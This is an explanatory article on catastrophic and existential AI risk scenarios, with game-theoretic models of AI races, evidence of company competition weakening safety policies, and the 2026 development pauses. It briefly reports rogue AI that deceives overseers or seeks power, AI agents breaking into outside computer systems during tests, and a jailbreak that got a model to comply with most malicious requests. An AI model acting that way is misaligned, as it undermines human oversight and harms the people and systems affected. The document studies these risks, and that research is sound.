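# Catastrophic and Existential Risk Scenarios from AI over the Next 10 to 30 Years: Races, Warfare, Infrastructure Collapse and Loss of Control

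## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and where do the scenarios come from?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems contribute to a global disaster. People might use them to do harm, depend on them and suffer when they fail, or lose the ability to restrain them. Researchers, officials and AI developers have described many such disasters that could happen within the next 10 to 30 years: a careless race between developers, a war between great powers, nuclear escalation, mass killing by autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), a collapse of computing infrastructure, an engineered epidemic, and the loss of human control over AI itself. Each is a scenario, meaning a chain of events that leads from a first cause to a catastrophe. Some scenarios begin with events that have already happened,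 while others rest mostly on argument.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, but definitions set different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, with recovery still possible. That 10% includes people who are affected but not killed. One of the paper's examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under 10% of those then alive. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues) uses the phrase "a significant portion of the human population" and gives no figure. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) limits the term to human extinction or the end of civilisation. Estimates of the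 chance of an "AI catastrophe" may therefore refer to very different events.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's capacity to recover or to govern its own future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential disaster differs from a merely catastrophic one in being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint that estimates no probabilities, treats these three outcomes as separate endpoints.

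Extinction means that no human being is left alive, so a disaster that killed seven billion people would fall short of it. People live scattered over the planet, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that some go months without outside contact or keep several years of food. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain how it would reach these people. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, took up this problem in a study of AI and extinction.

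Irreversible collapse means people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Nobody knows how likely this is. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that the probability is extremely low, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the question open and important. The evidence is bound to be thin, since no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Even if one did, it would be hard to tell quickly whether the collapse was irreversible, because a society that had not recovered after a century might still recover in the next.

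Permanent disempowerment differs from the other scenarios because it can happen without a disaster first. People could be numerous and well off and still have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation is going. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to disempowerment on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a practical test of whether people can still challenge decisions, change objectives and replace the systems that make those decisions.

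Whether disempowerment belongs on the list depends partly on values. Carlsmith includes it as a premise of his argument, but he acknowledges that someone who expects a good future even with misaligned AI systems in charge will think the loss smaller. Misaligned systems are those whose goals differ from the ones their developers or users intended. Ord's definition leaves some room for that view, since he lets "humanity" include new kinds of moral agents that humans might create.

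### From first cause to failed recovery

An existential scenario that passes through a disaster has five links:

1. First cause. A system malfunctions, someone misuses it, or a company or state deploys it recklessly.
2. Spread. The effects travel beyond the place where they began, through networks, infection or retaliation.
3. Failure of intervention. People notice too late, have no means of stopping the process, or cannot agree to use the means they have.
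4. Catastrophe. The harm reaches the scale of millions of deaths.
5. Failure of recovery. The survivors cannot restore what they lost, or there are no survivors.

A scenario that stops after the fourth link is catastrophic but not existential. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a slightly longer version of the sequence and insist that each step needs its own evidence, because the steps depend on different facts. For example, a laboratory test can establish that a model can find unknown flaws in the software of power stations, but it provides no evidence about the later steps. Whether a blackout would cross borders depends on how the grids connect, whether engineers could restart the stations by hand depends on staff and spare parts, and whether anyone would starve depends on food stocks and transport.

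Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the same thought into a formula. They ask how a risk gets past three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) and write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe of some size. Given such a catastrophe, g is the probability that it becomes global despite the response. Given a global catastrophe, e is the probability that it causes extinction.

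As an invented example, if c is 10%, g is 10% and e is 1%, then p is 1 in 10,000. If an experiment doubled the estimate of c, p would double to 1 in 5,000. But if the true value of e were 0.001%, p would fall by a factor of a thousand. Most work on AI systems themselves concerns c, so the best-studied factor may be the one that contributes least to the uncertainty in p.

The formula has limits. Its authors did not model how the layers interact, and a disaster that cuts communications also cuts the response to it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that safeguards which look separate can fail together when they rely on the same networks or institutions. A figure for g or e taken from ordinary accidents, in which most of the safeguards still work, could then be far too low. The formula also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which has no catastrophe in the middle. For existential risk as a whole, Sienicki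 and Sienicki therefore use a sum:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three existential endpoints, C is a specified catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after that catastrophe. The last term covers futures in which people lose control of events without any single disaster. Omitting it requires assuming that such futures have zero probability.

### How the list of scenarios grew

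In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger argued that public debate had focused on two scenarios, mild harms such as unemployment and a superintelligent machine that turns the world into paperclips. They set out to map the possibilities in between, and produced a grid of several dozen scenarios with two axes. One axis is the AI's power, which indicates roughly how long people have to prepare. It runs from narrow systems, good at one kind of task, through "young" AI that is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, to mature AI that has already taken over. The other axis is who or what acts, which indicates where to aim prevention. This could be a person who blunders, a terrorist, a company that knowingly takes a risk, an AI with the wrong goals, several parties caught in an arms race, or nobody in particular.

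Some of the early entries require only narrow AI. One is a computer virus that models its surroundings, adapts to many kinds of hardware and writes convincing emails to trick people into installing it. Such a virus becomes a global danger if the hardware it infects is everywhere, or if that hardware is rare but has global reach, as nuclear control systems do. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that a virus that hit only one domain would not cause extinction. They thought a global catastrophe would require many viruses at once, or a single one that could reach almost every computer and was designed to do maximum damage. If the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies might keep up, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines.

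Their military entries include an autonomous army that attacks people because of a mistaken command, an AI planner that chooses a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and clouds of small killer drones. They thought cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn drones into weapons of mass destruction, but that drones were more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. Other entries, such as self-driving cars that hunt people, have little support beyond being imaginable. The grid shows what is conceivable and leaves the relative probabilities to future work.

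Avin and colleagues, writing in the same year about global catastrophes of every kind, listed AI weapons as one of eight examples, alongside asteroids and super-eruptions. They classified disasters by the critical system that breaks, the way the damage spreads, and the failure to prevent or contain it. This classification shows that very different causes can have similar effects. An asteroid strike, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all dim the sun and ruin harvests. This is useful for studying AI scenarios, because much of the evidence about their later stages has nothing to do with AI. For example, crops would fail after a nuclear war whether a person or software started it.

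The scheme with the clearest causal divisions came five years later. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, dropped the axis of AI power and sorted by cause alone. They named four sources of risk:

- Malicious use, where someone intends the harm. A terrorist group that designs a pathogen with AI is their leading case.
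- An AI race, where the cause is structural. Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand over control, although none of them wants the outcome.
- Organisational risks, where the cause is an accident. A laboratory with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous model or lose it to thieves. The comparisons are with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle.
- Rogue AIs, where the cause lies inside the system. It might pursue a flawed goal to an extreme, change its goals over time, seek power, or deceive the people who oversee it.

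Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately included unlikely outcomes, some of them mutually exclusive, because they wanted to ask what could go wrong before it did. They conceded that the AI of 2023 could not contribute to some of the risks they listed.

Later writers classify the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has three main groups: misuse, misalignment, and systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through society. It treats races and accidents as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as sources of risk. This fits the causal chain better, because a race does harm indirectly. It can hurry a faulty system into use or help to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists risks of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. They include a war that one state starts to keep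 a rival from obtaining AGI, and a catastrophe caused by accumulated smaller harms. The paper treats these risks as independent, so a developer who solved misalignment would still face the others. No scheme separates the risks cleanly, however. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

### Five kinds of evidence

The support for these scenarios comes from observed events, experiments, formal models, historical analogy and expert judgement.

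Observed events are the most solid evidence. The AI Incident Database, which Grey and Segerie describe, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Turchin and Denkenberger point to the 2017 ransomware outbreaks WannaCry and Petya, which show that malicious software can spread worldwide. But no AI incident has come close to killing millions of people, so these events provide a good deal of evidence about how disasters might start, some about how they might spread, and almost none about recovery from a global one.

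Experiments can test an initial cause of catastrophe before it does damage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The result is alarming, but it concerns only design. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes several more hard steps, which the experiment did not test.

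Formal models derive consequences from stated assumptions, and they are often the only way to study spread at a scale nobody can test. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 model of two networks that depend on each other, as electricity and communications do. Failures pass back and forth between them, which makes the pair more fragile than either network alone. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but engineers would have to determine whether real grids have that structure.

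Historical analogies are harder to interpret. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. The episode is good evidence that intervention can depend on one person, but a single near miss is not enough to estimate how often such events happen. History also includes reassuring cases, such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, which all developed standards and regulators that manage serious hazards.

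The remaining source is expert judgement, which matters most where there is no other evidence, chiefly at the last link in the chain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a 2015 report that gave probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse. Nobody can check such figures against a record of past collapses. Sienicki and Sienicki would prefer to measure the middle of the chain: how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. Exercises and incident reports can help estimate all three, although success in small crises may not carry over to a very large one.

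### AI in late 2026, and the problem of the long horizon

By October 2026 the most capable models write and run software, use other programs as tools, and work for long stretches without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that its tasks do not measure reliably beyond that. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports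 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Models do less well at open-ended work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? Early evidence from two case studies* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

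Projecting such trends over 10 to 30 years is close to hopeless. METR's measure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the recent pace at roughly every four. Over ten years, doubling every seven months multiplies the starting figure by about 145,000, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about a billion, some 7,400 times more. Neither result describes a task that any one person has ever done. The trend could also slow if chips, electricity or money run short or governments step in, or speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research itself. The later links of the chain will change as well, since nobody knows how many power stations and weapons will depend on AI in the 2040s, or how good people will have become at managing it.

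Turchin and Denkenberger's article shows how such forecasts can age. They expected future AI viruses to use human language only "to some extent", but within a few years chatbots were writing fluent prose. Their dates came from a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, later than many forecasters now expect. Around a tenth of those researchers had expected it as early as 2023.

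## How can a race lead to disaster when no competitor wants one?

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states try to build or deploy more capable AI before their rivals do. If precautions take time, a competitor that takes them can lose to one that does not, and then has to live with whatever the winner built. Each may therefore skip some precautions, which raises the risk for all of them, even if they all dread a disaster. Economists and philosophers have modeled this argument as mathematical games. The games show which conditions the argument needs, some of which are open to doubt, but they cannot establish that a real race is under way.

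### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models start from the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe them:

- The number of teams, n.
- Capability, c, which is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ.
- The safety level, s, which each team chooses. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
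- Enmity, e, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. It also runs from 0 to 1.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ determines how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

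Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. Gain and cost balance when

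s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk and four teams a 75% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, although only because the model allows for perfect safety.

The mathematics changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. The probability of disaster is

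1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap Δ between the best two teams. The second team can overtake only by going below the leader's safety level by at least Δ, which would give it s − Δ at best. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader that took more precautions than this would invite the second team to overtake. The probability of disaster is

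1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e, and

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving them more information. A team that knows nothing plans for an average position, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has a new reason to cut corners. Public information can still be safer than private information when μ and enmity are low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk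 from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### A race between two developers

A game with two developers and two choices makes the conflict easier to see. The numbers are only an illustration. A careful winner causes a disaster with probability 5% and a careless winner with probability 30%. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − e, and a disaster 0. Two equally careful or equally careless developers each win half the time, but a careless developer always beats a careful one. One developer's expected payoffs are:

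| Its choice and its rival's | Payoff | e = 0.2 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.95(1 − e/2) | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| Careless against a careful rival | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both careless | 0.70(1 − e/2) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Careful against a careless rival | 0.70(1 − e) | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The column for high enmity shows a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a developer gets 0.70 by being careless and 0.57 by being careful. If its rival is careless, it gets 0.42 by being careless and 0.14 by being careful. Carelessness is better in both cases, so both developers choose it and get 0.42 each, when they would have had 0.57 each if both had been careful. The risk of disaster is then 30% instead of 5%, which neither developer wanted.

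When enmity is low, mutual care yields 0.855 and carelessness against a careful rival still yields 0.70, so neither developer wants to switch to carelessness. Mutual care yields 0.95(1 − e/2), where e is enmity, and this falls to 0.70 at an enmity of about 0.53. Below that level mutual care is stable, but so is mutual carelessness, because being the only careful developer is always worse than being careless too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each side would gladly be careful if it could count on the other to do the same.

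How much a developer must trust its rival before being careful is the better choice depends on the level of enmity, e. At e = 0.2, the developer must think there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will be careful. At e = 0.5, it must be at least 93% sure, so two developers who both prefer mutual care could still end up careless because of a fairly small doubt about each other.

The two games need different remedies. In an assurance problem, talks, inspections and visible commitments can be enough, since they give each side reason to expect the other to be careful. They are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knew its rival was careful would still gain by being careless. Somebody has to change the payoffs, by punishing carelessness or making defeat less painful. At e = 0.8, a penalty for carelessness worth more than 0.13 makes mutual care stable, but mutual carelessness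 also remains stable until the penalty exceeds 0.28. A penalty between the two only turns the dilemma into an assurance problem, in which the developers would still need to trust each other.

A worse disaster has a similar effect. Suppose it is worth −C instead of 0. A developer then gains by breaking mutual care only if e is greater than about 0.53(1 + C), which is impossible once C reaches 1. So the prisoner's dilemma disappears if disaster is as far below total defeat as total defeat is below victory. But mutual carelessness stays stable however large C becomes. A developer with a careless rival faces a 30% risk whatever it does, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. This may help explain the puzzle Tan takes up in *The Suicide Region*, which is why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could fail catastrophically.

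### Which game are the competitors playing?

Researchers disagree about how this can happen. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same answer for states, using a formula in which each state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If making AI safe slows capability down, both states cut safety to the minimum. This result depends on the formula leaving out any disaster that would harm both states. The paper justifies the omission by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate danger while misalignment lies in the future. But the formula would not describe the payoffs of a government that took misalignment seriously.

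*Against racing to AGI* sets out the dilemma as supporters of racing see it, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. It argues that they overrate racing, because the winner also faces the risks and may not achieve domination. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They conclude that these assumptions would make a race so dangerous that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance problem. In work published by RAND, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to the game could create conditions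 for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, calculate where one game gives way to the other. Two states choose between pausing the development of superintelligence, which carries no risk of catastrophe in the model, and racing, which carries a 15% risk if the racer wins. A state that pauses can still win, which is impossible in the simple game above. C is again the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. For two evenly matched states, when a loser gets nothing and uncertainty about the technology is low, their formulas give three ranges:

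- If C is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are unequal, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% based on expert surveys, and nobody knows what C a real government has in mind. Leaders' public statements are weak evidence too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if every competitor paused. That is the preference of someone in an assurance problem, but he gave up nothing by stating it.

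### Does safety have to cost speed?

*Racing to the Precipice* subtracts each team's safety level from its score, so in that model precautions always put a team at a disadvantage. In practice, some precautions surely don't. A test that makes a product more reliable may help a company sell it, and a race puts no pressure on a developer to skip such a test. The argument applies to precautions that use time, staff or computing power that would otherwise go into capability.

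Making safety research more productive does not remove the problem, because a race could cancel part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, while arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, the companies spend 50% on capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the old speed falls to 63%. But because speed is now less dangerous, the companies raise their capability share to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so safety research still reduces the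 risk, but by less than a laboratory measurement would suggest.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. Two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a slower speed g. A firm that stays at or below the threshold runs no risk. Once either firm goes beyond it, both face the chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, λ, which is the constant risk that would make a race worth as much to the firms as the real, changing risk does:

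- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the risk is the same everywhere beyond the threshold. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to hold the firms back.

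In Gan's model, companies face some risk at every speed, and better safety research leads them to go faster because it makes each speed less dangerous. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, safety progress encourages restraint because it raises the level that firms can reach without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. Real safety research probably has both effects. A better way to detect deception in AI models could reassure a company enough to train a larger one, or it could let the company earn more from models it already knows to be safe.

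### How much does the winner take?

Most of these results depend on how much a company gains from being ahead. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If a lead mattered half as much, the companies would put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would go as fast as the model allows, and the probability would rise to 81%.

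Nobody knows how large the prize is. Customers can switch to a later and better model, which weakens a commercial lead. The argument that the winner takes everything usually relies on a military advantage, or on AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. *Against racing to AGI* first assumes, for the sake of argument, that the winner takes everything, and later questions this. If the winner would not take everything, enmity in the two-developer game is lower than it looks, and the competitors may be in an assurance problem without realising it. Their beliefs about the prize matter more than its true size, because they act on those beliefs.

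### Who suffers the disaster?

Sharing a disaster gives each developer a stake in its rival's restraint. It also lets each developer ignore much of the harm it causes. Gan puts the second effect into a formula. A company compares the benefit of one more month of delay, measured as the reduction in cumulative risk, with what the month costs it. Under a common rule, N companies would accept the delay whenever the benefit is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A company in a race accepts it only if the benefit is at least

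Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. N multiplies r because each company counts only its own part, 1/N, of the danger it adds. The remaining term is the lure of the prize. With Gan's figures (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), a common rule would accept a month of delay for a benefit of 0.25%, while a racing company would demand about 8.3%.

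A competitor might act recklessly even if it alone would bear all the harm from a failure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which an unsafe player risks only its own winnings. Two safe players earn 59 each on average, but a safe player who meets an unsafe one falls behind and earns only 5.4, so even a very dangerous gamble can look worthwhile. Mutual safety becomes stable when the unsafe player's risk of ruin reaches about 51.5%, but mutual recklessness also remains stable until that risk passes about 92%.

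These models include developers' fear for their own profits or survival but leave out everyone else's losses, even though most of the people a global disaster would harm are not developers. Developers who cooperated perfectly could therefore still agree to take more risk than the public would accept.

### What can rivals see?

The finding that information is dangerous comes from a game in which each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. When competitors can watch and respond to each other, information may make restraint possible, because a firm that slows down can see whether its rival does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a delay between building a model and deploying it lets a firm that cheats get ahead in secret. If racing is moderately dangerous, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough.

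In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms that can stop but cannot restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they find out slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But a moderate improvement in monitoring can also eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, because a firm that is unsure whether its rival is rational may prefer to wait and see, and quicker detection makes waiting less risky. Very fast detection restores that equilibrium.

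These results are compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*. A leader that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, but a leader that knows the rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. An inspection system could reveal both facts at once, and the models do not show which would influence the leader more.

### When would regulation help?

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every company. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. A voluntary pledge by all three to move slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. A binding common rule could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but the companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, and a period of development that takes 18 months in a race would take 69. If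 the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the probability would still be 47%. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A rule about safety alone has a weaker effect, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. Forcing each company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk in a race to about 54%. Publishing every discovery immediately would in theory work as well as the common rule, since no company could get ahead. But real companies publish late or keep some of their work private, and their discoveries also reach foreign rivals.

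How well rules work also depends on the chance of catching those who break them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which teams divide the market according to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing if others find it out. An unsafe team twice as fast as its only rival would take two-thirds of the market if it went undetected. A 25% chance of exposure would cut its average share to a half, the same as it would get by being safe. The calculation leaves out the final prize, so it applies best to long races, where the income from many rounds can outweigh that prize.

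The case for limiting the number of companies, or their resources, is less clear. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves effort from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the result safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market. Beyond a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

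All these remedies depend on someone who can make and enforce rules. A government can do that for companies in its own country, but competing states have no authority above them. They have to rely on agreements that each can check and would want to keep. A state that expects to lose the race may consider other means, including a preventive war.

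## Are AI companies and governments racing now, and does safety suffer?

American AI companies are competing with each other for customers, investors and the best models, while the United States and China are competing for technological and military advantage. There is strong evidence that the companies are racing. The evidence for a race between the two countries is mixed, and whether they are in one depends on what counts as a race.

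### Competition between companies

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). This doesn't prove a race, since a company without rivals would also build data centres if it expected enough customers. The timing of releases is better evidence. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), and 19 days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026).

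Insiders and critics both describe a race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic now in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom". Investors add to the pressure. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible share sale and that Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

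### Evidence that competition weakens safety

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

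This is unusually direct evidence, because a company changed a written safety rule and made the new one depend on its position in the race. The new rule also resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models will soon belong to companies that may be less careful, and the world may be no safer. But such a condition fails when competitors are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

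Evidence about testing is less direct. A press feature reproduced by Readwise describes Anthropic in early 2025, days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as sprinting to keep up with competitors that were rushing out their own models. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The feature calls this a bad moment to "tap the brakes", which he had in effect promised to do when he helped found the company. The episode shows the pressure on a company's safety testers but doesn't prove that anyone cut a test short.

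Safety work can also suffer when a company divides up its resources. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had broken a commitment to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning future superintelligent systems. OpenAI disbanded the team that year. A race would explain this, but so would an internal disagreement about whether the work was useful.

Chinese developers publish less about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American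 models.

These figures fit the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risks. They don't show that competition caused the difference, because the companies also differ in money, regulation and customers. Whether a model will help criminals is also a different question from whether its developers can control it.

### The pauses of 2026

Several leading AI companies voluntarily stopped work in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, so competition does not always override caution.

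In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* described that run as still on hold in mid-September, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it had restarted on August 28, six days before GPT-6 Astra came out.

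These pauses were short compared with a development cycle of many months, but two weeks is still a real sacrifice when rival launches are 19 days apart. The pauses are somewhat reassuring because they show that a company under pressure can stop for a few weeks after a serious incident. It is much less certain whether a company would stop for a year, or stop before an incident happened.

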